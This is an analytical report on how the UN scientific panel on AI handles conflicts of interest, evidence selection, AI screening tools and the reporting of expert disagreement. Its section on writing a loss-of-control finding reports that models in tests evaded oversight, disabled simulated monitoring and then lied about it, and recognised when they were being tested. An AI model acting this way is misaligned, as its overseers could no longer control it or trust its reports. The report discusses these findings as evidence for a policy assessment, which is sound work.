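The IPCC relies on trust in its conflict-of-interest committee. When it was created in 2011, the committee consisted of the 13 elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two legal experts (IPCC, 2018). The conflict-of-interest policy also covers those 13 leaders, so they were judging colleagues and one another. The committee may have to tell others that a conflict exists. Under the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024), the organisation keeps each form for five years after the assessment cycle and then destroys it.

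The IPCC was cautious because the task group that drafted its policy thought the rules for salaried staff at international organisations were unsuitable for volunteers and might deter them from taking part (IPCC, 2018). UN Panel members are also unpaid, but a public list of their employers, grants and company shares would take little of their time, and the Panel could keep details about their families confidential.

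The EU has the strictest rule on employment. The European Commission's *Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025), an article of the regulation on the panel, bars experts from having a job or contract with an AI provider during their term if it could affect their independence. An earlier draft ruled out any "financial or other interests" in a provider. Under the final wording, an expert who owns shares in an AI company must declare them but does not automatically lose their seat.

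ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) asked that any expert who declared a conflict of interest be ineligible. It also pointed out that the draft required experts to have no conflicts, yet instructed the chair to consider possible conflicts when assigning work. The European Union kept that instruction, which was sensible because whether an expert has a conflict often depends on the task. An expert whose wife works for a maker of medical AI should not assess diagnostic tools, but could reasonably assess the effect of chatbots on elections.

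The UN may have a fuller procedure than the resolution suggests. Kahl writes that it assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed measures where necessary, including recusal from particular subjects. Kahl treats this as good practice, and it is probably better than relying on disclosure, but outsiders don't know which members agreed to step aside, or from what. Tucker and colleagues think it is up to governments and the UN secretariat to manage interests better. In the meantime, nothing in the resolution stops the 40 members from publishing their own declarations.

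### Should company employees sit on the panel?

Company employees may know how often a model misbehaved before its release and what unreleased systems can do. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, argue that people in industry have "unparalleled information" about capabilities and risks, and may share more of it if they meet the experts regularly. Excluding them altogether would protect a panel's independence but could leave it relying on what companies choose to publish.

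Company employees' knowledge of frontier models is a better reason to consult them than to give them seats. Employees usually have a duty of confidentiality, so a member from a company may know that a draft is wrong but be unable to show why. Some company employees also do not work on frontier models. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that works with governments and charities, and Joëlle Barral's work at Google DeepMind includes healthcare. Both have useful expertise, but their biographies do not suggest that they joined the Panel to explain how companies train frontier models.

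Barring everyone with a company post could also reduce the UN Panel's regional knowledge. It would remove two of the eight African members, including Tadesse, one of only three who clearly work on the continent.

Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise while governments were still negotiating. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write the annual report. Its members could not work for a company or a government, or earn significant consulting income from either. Four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists would assess the evidence, and each could include at most three people with ties to industry or civil society. A separate industry council of large developers, smaller firms and businesses that use AI would meet the committee at least three times a year. It could comment on the draft and add a footnote if all its members agreed.

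The proposal would not necessarily have reduced the share of industry experts by much. They would have held three places in a group of 15 to 20, or 15% to 20%, while the eight members of the UN Panel with company posts make up 20%. But the proposal would have kept industry experts out of the final decisions, whereas all 40 members of the UN Panel, including those eight, help to settle the report. Any company objection would also have appeared in a footnote attributed to the industry council, so readers could recognise it.

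The compromise has gaps. It would admit former employees immediately, while the European Medicines Agency would make them wait three years. Its definition of industry ties covers jobs and consulting income but does not mention shares, so someone could leave an AI company and join the committee days later while still holding its stock. The working groups would decide by consensus, which could let a single industry member delay a finding. Morse and colleagues partly address this by asking the groups to include every credible position. The proposal also does not make clear whether a professor at a state university counts as a government employee.

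### When a member should step aside

Disclosing a tie may not be enough, because the tie remains. Four panel members are already publicly known to work for large technology firms, but a minister who knows this still cannot tell whether a passage on company safety tests would have been tougher without them. The minister can ignore the tie or distrust the whole report, and neither is a good response. Tucker and colleagues therefore want a standing committee on conflicts, rules for recusal and attention to balance in author teams.

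Recusal suits the European Medicines Agency because its experts often judge one medicine made by one company. It works less well for a broad AI report, because a Microsoft employee who left every discussion that affected Microsoft would miss most of the UN Panel's work.

The September brief on the Hugging Face break-in was narrower and concerned OpenAI's agents. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so the Panel member employed by Microsoft had an obvious reason to step aside. The Panel does not appear to have disclosed whether any member did.

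The way the Panel organizes its working groups makes recusal harder. Bengio told the General Assembly that members had ranked and chosen their own groups, and that everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. This open access helps specialists catch one another's mistakes, but it also means that a member who steps aside from one group could still influence its text, unless the Panel restricts the member's access on that subject.

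Company experts could still contribute without helping to decide. The European Medicines Agency takes specialist advice on specific issues from "expert witnesses". Similarly, a UN Panel member could answer written questions about an employer, a competitor or a company in which the employer has invested, and then leave while the others agreed on the passage. Even if all eight members with company posts had to leave, 32 would remain.

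## How evidence is selected and weighed

Experts with no conflicts of interest can still mislead governments if they read an unrepresentative set of studies. For example, they could cite sound American research to argue that AI is destroying young people's jobs, or sound Danish research to question that claim. An assessment therefore needs a defensible way to choose and weigh studies.

### A selection procedure step by step

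The strictest procedure is the systematic review, which is standard in medicine. Reviewers write down how they will choose studies before they know the results.

Assessors begin with a question narrow enough to guide a search for evidence. For example, they might ask whether, since the release of ChatGPT, employment among workers in their early twenties has fallen further in occupations exposed to AI than in others. "How does AI affect jobs?" is too broad. They then search several databases and record the search terms and the date so that others can repeat the search.

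Next they apply inclusion rules. For the jobs question, they might accept any study, from any country and in any language, that uses payroll or tax records and compares exposed occupations with others, and reject forecasts. Authors who set these rules after seeing the results could reject studies for their findings, perhaps without noticing. Ideally, two people apply the rules separately and then resolve any disagreements.

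The authors also appraise the quality of each study they include. They might check whether young people's employment in the exposed occupations was already falling before ChatGPT was released, in which case AI may not be the cause. A weak study can stay in the review but should count for less. In the synthesis, the authors calculate an average effect if the studies are similar enough. Otherwise, they explain the pattern in words. In both cases, they state how confident they are. Counting the studies on each side would mislead readers, because a survey of 200 people would count as much as a whole country's tax records.

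The last step is to publish a record of the excluded evidence. Zabaleta and Lin (2026) did this in *SciLitBench* for a review of ways to automate literature reviews. Their search of three databases returned 42,981 records, of which they kept 1,819 based on titles and abstracts. They obtained the full text of 1,012, and 888 remained after further screening. They also rechecked 500 of the 36,816 records that AI models had rejected at the first stage and found two that belonged in the review.

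Even a rate of two in 500 would mean about 150 missing papers across all the rejected records. Because the sample was small, the true number could plausibly be as low as 20 or as high as 500. More than 800 promising records also never reached the full-text stage. Readers can identify both weaknesses only because Zabaleta and Lin published the counts.

### What the two AI assessments document

The usual alternative is for experts to cite the work they know. This is much faster, and experts often know which findings have not held up and which important papers a keyword search would miss. But they know best the work that is in their own field and language or by their colleagues. If they leave out a contrary study, readers cannot tell whether they rejected it or never saw it.

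The UN Panel's account of its work describes its meetings but no databases, search terms or inclusion rules. Its experts seem to have cited work they already knew. Panel members wrote or co-wrote five of the first 40 references. One of these is Bernhard Schölkopf's book chapter "Causality for Machine Learning", which the Panel cited for the idea that AI may be as transformative as the steam engine. A search on that subject would be more likely to find Nicholas Crafts's article on AI as a general-purpose technology, which the Panel also cited, but in support of a different sentence.

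The same volume of OECD school test results appears on the list as three separate entries, which suggests that members supplied their own references and nobody fully merged them. The list also includes a trade-press article about tests of a health assistant from Sber, the Russian group that employs one Panel member. There is no sign that this member proposed the article, but without a record of the selection, readers cannot check how it got there. None of this means the cited work is wrong.

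The 2026 Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, documents more. It gives an evidence cut-off of December 2025 and marks references that came from AI companies. It also states that the evidence is uneven. Evidence of harms from AI-generated media, for example, is solid, but evidence for some future risks depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Outside specialists read the early drafts and could point out missing studies. The description of the process covers writing and review, but not how the writers searched for evidence.

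Neither assessment could reasonably have run a systematic review for every finding. According to Zabaleta and Lin, one good review can take years and cost a six-figure sum in dollars, while the UN Panel had about three months for its whole report. The Panel could run full searches on a few disputed questions, such as the effect on young workers, and tell readers that it relied on its members' knowledge for the rest.

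### Why peer review cannot be the entry test

Admitting only peer-reviewed work, meaning papers that other researchers have checked for a journal or conference, could save a panel time but would exclude much of the best evidence on AI. Researchers usually post their papers online as preprints before review. Companies describe their tests of new models in documents called system cards, which no journal reviews. Independent evaluators such as METR often publish on their own websites.

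Waiting for peer review would also delay the use of new findings. In March 2025, METR posted its study of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The UN Panel cited both that post and the conference version, which is dated 2026. And reviewers rarely rerun experiments, which they may be unable to do if a paper concerns a company's closed model.

Under the Safety Report's founding rules, which the UK government published in 2024, "not all sources used will be peer-reviewed", but writers are to cite "only high-quality sources" and acknowledge the limits of their evidence. The rules do not define high quality. The first edition listed some indicators of it, including an original contribution, clear methods, a fair discussion of objections and influence among scientists. These are sensible, but most of them concern how well a document is written up. A system card could meet them and still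 leave out a test that the model failed. Treating influence as a sign of quality also favours laboratories that are already famous.

The IPCC has more detailed rules for grey literature, its term for material published outside peer-reviewed journals. Authors should prioritize peer-reviewed work. They may use reports from governments, companies and research institutes, but must judge the quality and validity of each one, and reviewers must be able to obtain a copy. Authors generally should not use newspapers and magazines as sources, and may not use blogs, social media or broadcasts. The IPCC tightened these rules after its 2007 report included a false claim about Himalayan glaciers from a grey source.

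The duty to judge each source and keep a copy would work well for an AI assessment. Several of the UN Panel's references link to web pages that their owners keep changing, such as Epoch AI's table of test scores and Anthropic's safety policy. A reader who follows the link next year may find different numbers or a different policy. The ban on blogs would be a poor fit because it would exclude METR's post while allowing a weak paper from an obscure journal.

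### Four questions to ask of any source

Peer review is useful because it gives readers some assurance that someone with no stake in a result has examined it. A panel can look for that assurance directly by asking who produced the evidence and whether others could check it. Even for honest and open work, it also matters whether the evidence measures what the panel claims it measures and whether anyone else has obtained the same result.

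The table applies these questions to three findings in the *Preliminary Report*. The first is METR's estimate of how quickly the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles. The second is Anthropic's account of how its Mythos model found long-hidden software flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, separately described using the model to find and fix flaws in its own code. The third is the relative fall in employment among young American workers in exposed occupations.

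| Finding | Who produced it? | Could others check it? | Does it measure what is claimed? | Has anyone else found the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | A non-profit evaluator that sells no models | Largely, since METR published its method | Yes for certain software tasks, but not for whole jobs | METR has repeated it on newer models, which is not independent confirmation |
| Software flaws | The company that built the model | Software makers can confirm each flaw, but Anthropic decided who could use the model | Yes for finding flaws, but not for the damage an attacker could do | Partly, in Mozilla's account |
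| Young workers' jobs | University economists | The method is public, but the payroll records are private | Yes for the fall in employment, less clearly for AI as its cause | A Danish study found almost no effect, in a different labour market |

None of the three pieces of evidence does well on every question. The company's evidence is better confirmed than the economists' study, although it comes from the source with the most to gain. Combining the answers into a single score would hide this, so a panel should report the weakness that matters for the claim it is making.

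METR's estimate strongly supports the statement that agents have improved quickly at certain software tasks. It supports much less strongly the UN Panel's projection that agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. That projection also depends on the trend continuing, as the Panel stated.

### The first 40 references

A reader can get a rough idea of the *Preliminary Report*'s evidence by sorting its references. The first 40 of the 386 fall into these groups:

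| Type of source | Number |
|---|---|
| Journal articles, conference papers and book chapters | 10 |
| Preprints | 10 |
| Company documents | 7 |
| Evaluators and research institutes | 6 |
| Official sources | 5 |
| News | 2 |

Some of these choices are debatable. The Safety Report counts as an official source because the British government published it, and an article in a mathematical society's newspaper counts as news. Someone else might classify two or three references differently, but the overall picture would be similar.

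By this count, a strict peer-review rule would have allowed at most ten of these 40 references in the form the Panel cited them. It would have excluded Epoch AI's test scores, the Safety Report and the cited study of whether models can recognise when they are being tested.

The count sorts documents by form, so it does not show how much of the evidence companies produced. Three of the ten preprints are mainly the work of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Adding these to the seven company documents brings the total from companies to at least ten. A paper cited as a preprint may also have been reviewed. The UN Panel cited the Google paper, on abilities that emerge in larger models, as a preprint, while Bengio and colleagues cited the version that a journal had accepted.

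There are also 37 separate pieces of evidence, not 40, because the Safety Report and Stanford University's AI Index each appear twice, and METR's study appears as both a web post and a conference paper.

How the UN Panel used a source matters more than what type of source it is. Four of the seven company documents set out safety policies, and the Panel cited them to show that developers had begun restricting models that exceed thresholds the developers had set themselves. A company is the best source on what its own policy is, but a much less reliable one on whether the policy works.

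The first 40 references are also unrepresentative because they come from the opening chapters, which are largely about what AI can do, who builds it and how to test it. The later references on health and children include many more journal articles. By the Safety Report's own marking, 31 of its first 40 references come from industry, largely because its first chapter opens with a list of AI products. Those 40 are a poor guide to all 1,451 of its references.

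### Evidence from the companies under assessment

The UN Panel wrote that companies largely design the methods for testing their own models, so assurance of safety depends mostly on "developer goodwill". Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel's own claims about AI's capabilities "rest heavily on developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". They think that if the Panel calls self-assessment a structural weakness, it must explain how it corrects for that weakness when it uses the results.

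They are right that the Panel gave no correction, but whether "heavily" is fair depends on how broadly "developer-adjacent" is defined. Their examples are test scores and the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The doubling time comes from METR, which is not a developer but needs developers' models to test. The mathematics and science scores come from Epoch AI, a research institute, and the Humanity's Last Exam scores come from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers.

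OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, the mathematics test on which the top score rose sharply, and has access to most of its problems. That does not prove that OpenAI trained a model on them. But despite its own warning about memorised answers, the Panel did not mention OpenAI's access when it reported the rise. The Panel's chart shows the "best published score" on each test without separating developers' measurements from those of outsiders.

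The simplest correction is to label research from AI companies. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside a reference if an AI company published it or employed more than half of its authors. The UN Panel could easily copy this rule, though it should apply it more consistently. The paper on AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts the structure of biological molecules, has no asterisk, although the great majority of its authors worked for Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs. The Google paper on emerging abilities has no asterisk either. This may be because both papers appeared in journals, but the definition makes no exception for journals.

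A label can alert readers to possible bias but doesn't show its direction. Companies usually have reason to overstate how useful their products are and understate the dangers, so a company's admission that its model deceived testers deserves more trust than its assurance that the model is safe. One exception is a report that a model can break into well-defended software, which warns of a danger but also advertises a powerful product.

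Independent testing would be a stronger correction, and how much access it needs depends on the claim. An evaluator who can send questions to a model can repeat a test and compare the scores. To rule out memorised answers, the evaluator may also need to search the training data. Checking whether a model is hiding an ability is harder still. In one method the UN Panel described, researchers train a separate program to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can try this on a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access.

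The Panel cannot order a company to provide that access, but it could state beside each major claim whether an outsider had confirmed the result and, if not, whether the company had refused to allow a check. Ministers would then know which claims depend on a company's own account, and companies would have a reason to cooperate.

### What a search will not find

Even a perfect search finds only published studies, and studies with striking or welcome results are more likely to be published. Researchers call this publication bias. For example, if a company ran ten safety tests on a model and published only the eight that the model passed, a careful review of the published tests would find no failures.

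Medical researchers partly address the problem of unpublished results by registering a trial before they know its result, so that others can notice if the result never appears. AI companies could register their planned safety tests with an outside body in the same way. A panel would then know how many results were missing, though not what they were.

The UN Panel's reference list also favours English, a bias the Panel itself found in research on AI's effects. Judging by their titles, only three of the 386 references are in another language: a French government page and two Russian posts about models from Sber and Yandex. Chinese developers often publish technical papers in English, so the Panel probably misses less research on models than on schools, courts or workplaces. The Panel has members from 37 countries, so it could search in several more languages without hiring anyone.

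Some harms are missing from the evidence because nobody measures them. The UN Panel gives the example of an AI-assisted scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages, so safeguards designed elsewhere may not fit it. If victims do not report such scams, or the police do not record whether AI was involved, no database will contain them. The OECD's record of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it misses harms that journalists do not cover. Bengio and colleagues found that AI's use in scams and blackmail was well documented, but that systematic data on the frequency and severity of the harm remained limited.

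A panel should distinguish between "researchers looked and found little harm" and "nobody has looked", because the second can easily be mistaken for the first in a short summary. The UN Panel lists gaps of this kind, including the lack of standard measurements of AI's environmental effects. It could also invite evidence from people outside research, such as consumer groups and trade unions. Their reports would seldom establish how common a harm is, but the Panel could use them to identify what to search for and which studies governments should fund.

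### AI tools for screening the literature

A full search can return tens of thousands of papers, so a panel with a year or less will be tempted to let AI do the first sorting. The UN Panel reported that AI-assisted screening may have reduced workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings. The study of article screening in its reference list was published in the *Journal of Dentistry*. A reduction in workload does not measure how many relevant studies the tool missed.

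Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, measured how many relevant references language models miss. They gave four models 790 references from a medical review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks, 93 of which were relevant. When the models received 100 references at a time, they found 95–100% of the relevant ones and correctly rejected 93–98% of the others. But when GPT-5 mini received 400 at a time, it found only 48% of the relevant ones. It still returned a complete, properly formatted table, so a user who had not tested it might not have noticed the omissions.

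Even the good results may overstate the models' performance. The review was already public, so the models might have learned its decisions during training. The researchers also reconsidered a human decision whenever one of the two leading models contradicted it in all ten runs, and changed five decisions as a result. These changes may have been correct, but the researchers would not have noticed errors that people and models both made.

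Other tests found more misses. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, which covered five reviews, two models found 90% to 100% of the relevant studies from titles and abstracts, while a third found 77% to 89%. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reported that a two-year research programme found 89% to 98%. Garrison (2026) had GPT-5 and a specialised tool rank abstracts for several medical reviews. Some studies that belonged in the reviews ranked so low that people would still have had to read every abstract.

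By one estimate, a person screening alone wrongly rejects about 13% of relevant studies, so a good automated tool may do at least as well. Suppose a search on AI and jobs returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 200 are relevant. A tool that correctly classifies 95% of both the relevant and the irrelevant abstracts would pass on 680 for people to read, including 190 of the relevant ones. Losing the other ten might not matter much if they were a random sample, but it would make an existing bias worse if the tool missed them because they use unfamiliar terms and come from countries with little AI research.

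In Zabaleta and Lin's test, a combination of freely downloadable models found every relevant paper and reduced the human work by about 90%, but the test contained at most 52 relevant papers. Their later check of rejected records suggests the combination missed perhaps 7% of the relevant papers in the full collection, with wide uncertainty. Spelling out the inclusion and exclusion criteria also improved the models' screening scores by about 29% on average. A panel therefore needs good written rules whether people or machines do the screening.

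The tools were much less reliable at extracting what a paper found. The models got the year of publication right 97% of the time, but even the best recovered only 30% of the evaluation results that the researchers had recorded and 25% of the limitations. The two-year programme reported far better extraction, with 85% to 98% of the data complete. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap, since filling in set variables is easier than identifying every limitation in an article. But the programme found that extraction was less complete for some kinds of study, including those with non-significant findings. An assessment that lost limitations and null results would make the evidence look more conclusive than it is.

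Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, reports that many evaluations of these tools come from their developers rather than independent researchers. The UN Panel found the same problem in safety testing. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces medical reviews, is running its own trial of two commercial tools and planned to have results in late 2026.

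In the meantime, a panel could reasonably follow the position statement by Flemyng (2025), which says that authors should justify their use of AI and declare it whenever a tool makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or how reliable it is. An AI panel should also name the model, because critics would object if it used an OpenAI model to sort evidence about OpenAI. Zabaleta and Lin tested only models that anyone can download, partly because a company can change a hosted model without researchers noticing. A panel that screened with a downloadable model could keep a copy, and a critic could run the same search again.

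## How conclusions are reached and disagreement is reported

Two experts can read the same well-chosen studies and still draw different conclusions, especially about future events. A panel therefore needs a rule for deciding what goes in its report and a way to tell readers how sure its members are. The rule matters most when a minority is right. Being outnumbered is weak evidence that the minority is wrong if everyone in the majority relies on the same data, as the scientists who assessed the Newfoundland cod did.

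### Four decision rules

Suppose 40 experts each estimate the chance that AI will cause a particular disaster within ten years. Thirty-four say 1% and six say 30%.

| Rule | What the report would probably contain | What readers learn about the six |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, meaning that nobody objects | "The disaster is possible" | Nothing, and nothing about the other 34 either |
| Supermajority of three-quarters | "The chance is about 1%" | Nothing, unless the rules allow a dissenting note |
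| Chair's final decision | Whichever view convinces the chair | It depends on the chair |
| Reporting every credible position | Both estimates, with the reasons and the number of experts behind each | Their estimate and their argument |

With consensus, none of the six members has to sign a statement they reject, but the resulting sentence would be true whether the figure were 1% or 30%. Any member can also hold out for weaker wording.

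A supermajority rule gives a clear answer but leaves out the six experts' estimates. The average of all 40 estimates is about 5%, five times the majority's figure. That average may be wrong too, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know that six experts put the risk so high. A chair can decide in an afternoon and take responsibility for the decision, though a different chair might have decided differently.

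Reporting every credible position preserves the most information, but somebody has to decide what is credible. If only one of the panel's 40 members thought a disaster was certain, giving that view equal space would mislead readers. A workable test is whether a position rests on evidence or an argument that the other members have tried to answer. The report should also include the number of members who hold each position.

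### "Broad consensus" in the Preliminary Report

The UN Panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements", although the UN General Assembly's resolution does not mention disagreement. The *Preliminary Report* claims a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. It says members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

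Maria Ressa gave a different account at the launch on 1 July. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, she called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. If all 40 members agreed on everything in the report, the disclaimer was unnecessary. Ressa was speaking by video link from an airport and may have simplified. But readers cannot tell whether one member could block a sentence, as under her account, or whether a sentence could stay in despite several objections, as under the written one.

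Tucker and colleagues complain of a "smoothed broad consensus". They want the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions and set out competing views where experts disagree. Their complaint is fair for only some parts of the report.

The economics chapter reports disagreement well. It cites cautious forecasts that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and intermediate ones that it will raise economic output by 5% to 7%. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The UN Panel also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, and notes that most of the disagreement was among experts considering the same scenario for AI progress. They differed mainly over how labour markets would absorb AI.

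At the launch, Yoshua Bengio gave journalists a different explanation, saying that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have different pictures of where AI is heading. If he is right, a finance minister should watch what new models can do, whereas the survey's explanation makes how firms adopt them more important. Both explanations could be partly true, because the survey's main figures run only to 2030 and disagreement about AI's capabilities may divide economists more over longer periods. The report would have been more useful if it had said that the reasons for the disagreement are disputed.

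The report contradicts itself on whether AI has influenced elections. One chapter says there are documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced" by AI-generated deepfakes. Fifteen pages later, a box says that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and others contest this.

The report shows even less disagreement about AI's future. At the launch, Bengio said that it "really hammers" the uncertainty, and he described researchers who expect progress to plateau, continue on trend or accelerate. The report does make some of its projections conditional, but its list of possible trajectories gives a single path, from early agents to self-improving ones and "exponential acceleration", with no plateau.

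Many governments will see even less disagreement than this. The UN Panel's web page offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. The summary does not mention any dispute among experts, so an official who reads only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish will not learn from it that the economists disagreed.

### The chair's decision in the Safety Report

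The UK government's 2024 rules required the Safety Report's writers to state clearly where experts agree and to acknowledge "where and why" they do not. The 2026 edition largely does so. For progress up to 2030, Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. On jobs, they trace part of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

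For the first report, government advisers could also record dissent, as Ireland's did. The 2026 edition's contents page lists no appendix of objections, and the section on loss of control, where an objection would be unsurprising, has no dissenting footnote. Perhaps every adviser was satisfied, or perhaps they were not offered the option again. The introduction says that contributors "differ on some points" but does not identify the contributors or the points.

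A phrase such as "some experts think" is no substitute for a dissenting note, because it describes a debate in the field without showing whether the chair, the writers or the advisers hold either view. The disclaimer makes this harder to work out, because it gives Bengio ultimate responsibility for the report but says the text does not necessarily represent his views. The sensible reading is that he is responsible for the fairness of the account, whether or not he agrees with every sentence. That arrangement suits a report that sets out rival positions better than one that delivers verdicts.

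### The IPCC's calibrated language

The IPCC gives its authors fixed terms for uncertainty, on two scales. The first is confidence, which has five levels from very low to very high. Authors base it on the evidence, which they rate as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement, which they rate as low, medium or high. Confidence is highest when evidence is robust and agreement is high.

The second scale is likelihood, which authors use when they can estimate a probability. These are the main terms:

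| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Fixed terms for likelihood help prevent people from agreeing on a phrase while meaning different odds by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

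Defining probability terms has limited effect because readers do not absorb the definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each term conveyed. The answers differed significantly from the official ranges, even among people who had the definitions in front of them. A later experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages found that readers interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, taking "very likely" to mean something less probable and "very unlikely" to mean something more probable. Printing the numbers beside the words in each sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning, and an AI panel could easily do this from the start.

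The *Preliminary Report* does not define terms for likelihood, and it relies heavily on "may". In the executive summary, AI "may have reduced" the work of screening research papers, which is an estimate from existing studies. The same summary uses "may" to forecast something without precedent, that the gap between AI's capabilities and its safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Tucker and colleagues are right to ask for calibrated terms here.

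Likelihood terms would still be hard to apply to the gravest AI risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with nuclear power, where engineers can estimate the probability of an accident from the probabilities of component failures because they can list most of the ways a reactor fails. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose system that operates in open-ended settings. The paper finds that most analyses of catastrophic AI risk remain qualitative and leave uncertainty and disagreement implicit in the narrative. It calls for better numerical methods, including one that gives broad bands of risk and documents the assumptions behind them. Until such methods mature, it is more honest to state a level of confidence than a percentage. A low-confidence finding on loss of control over AI would be admissible under the IPCC's guidance, which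 reserves such findings for subjects of major concern and asks authors to explain why they included them.

### One finding written two ways

A smoothed finding on loss of control, close to what the *Preliminary Report* says, might read:

> The risk of losing control of AI agents is growing as they become more autonomous, and current oversight cannot manage it.

The second version uses the evidence that Bengio and colleagues had collected by December 2025. They use no formal confidence scale, so the confidence levels are illustrative.

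> AI models sometimes evade oversight in laboratory tests (high confidence: robust evidence, high agreement). Experts dispute whether future systems could escape human control permanently (low confidence: limited evidence, low agreement). Some consider this plausible, with results as severe as human extinction. In tests, models have disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and the length of task that agents can complete has doubled about every seven months. Other experts consider permanent escape implausible because they expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Agents still lose track of long tasks and cannot reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Experts disagree mainly about what future systems will be able to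 do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them, and the evidence does not support estimating the probability of a permanent escape.

A minister who reads the first version learns that there is a danger and that it is increasing, but not how large it is or that some specialists think it will never materialise. From the second version, she learns that the dispute concerns the future more than the laboratory results, and that governments can influence deployment before the dispute is settled. Bengio and colleagues break deployment down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what an AI system can access and what it has permission to do.

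The longer version is also easier to correct because it states the evidence it relies on, which dates from 2025. Since then, the break-in at Hugging Face has meant that some of the argument is no longer only about laboratory results, and METR has found that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about twice as fast. The sentence about long tasks now looks weak, and readers can see which side's case this weakens. The smoothed version omits the evidence it depends on, so these developments wouldn't require any change to it.

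It also has drawbacks. It is several times as long, and opponents of regulation can easily quote its sentence about experts who find the whole idea implausible.

### Does visible disagreement help those who want delay?

People who profit from inaction use scientific disagreement to justify it. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. At the launch of the *Preliminary Report*, Ressa worried that careful, hedged warnings are quiet and that "quiet loses to loud". She hoped the report would bring governments to "the same reality". On this view, a panel that publishes its disagreements gives ministers a reason to wait for the next report, and waiting could be harmful with AI.

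The case for openness is that people lose trust when they discover a hidden doubt. In 1989 a British expert committee judged the risk to humans from "mad cow disease" to be remote, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Officials repeated the reassurance for years without the warning. When the government announced in 1996 that the disease had probably spread to people, the public felt betrayed, according to the official inquiry, and trust in government statements about risk fell. This is only one case, and some of the anger came from the reassurance being wrong, which openness would not have changed. But the public would have had less reason to feel deceived if it had also heard the warning.

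Smoothing over disagreement about AI does little to prevent delay. The disagreement over loss of control was already public in February, in a report whose chair also co-chairs the UN Panel, so a lobbyist can quote it whatever the Panel writes. Officials who read only the UN's report are the most likely to miss the disagreement, and they may feel misled when the lobbyist shows it to them.

How a panel describes a disagreement probably matters more than whether it mentions it. Writing only that "experts disagree about loss of control" invites delay. The report is harder to exploit if the panel first states what both sides accept, including that models have evaded oversight in tests, and then what they dispute. A government can then also argue openly that a severe risk justifies precautions before the experts agree. Whether to accept that argument is a political choice, and a panel that hides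 the dispute partly makes that choice itself.

### Severe outcomes that few experts expect

Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim.

Climate science offers some support for this. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC had no agreed way to estimate it. The IPCC disclosed this, but the range was repeated more widely than the caveat. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues later argued that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama", partly because their profession values restraint. The IPCC reported the finding better in 2021, when it gave a likely range and added,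 with low confidence, that under very high emissions a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be excluded.

This tendency has exceptions. The IPCC's false claim about Himalayan glaciers exaggerated the danger, and Tucker and colleagues think the UN Panel gives catastrophic risk too much prominence. Negotiation can also remove reassuring claims. Bengio mentioned a plateau to journalists, saying there was "no evidence" for it, and the report's list of trajectories omits it. Outsiders cannot check whether the report is a floor without a record of what members cut.

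A panel can reduce the pull towards the centre by collecting opinions before negotiations start. The IPCC's guidance warns authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that each author write down their own judgement first. In the example of the 40 experts, the six estimates of 30% would then be recorded before the other 34 experts had spoken. The panel could publish these estimates alongside a description of how bad the outcome would be. The numbers would still be opinions, and few of the UN Panel's members specialise in loss of control, so the reasons behind each estimate would deserve more space than the count.

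## How drafts are reviewed

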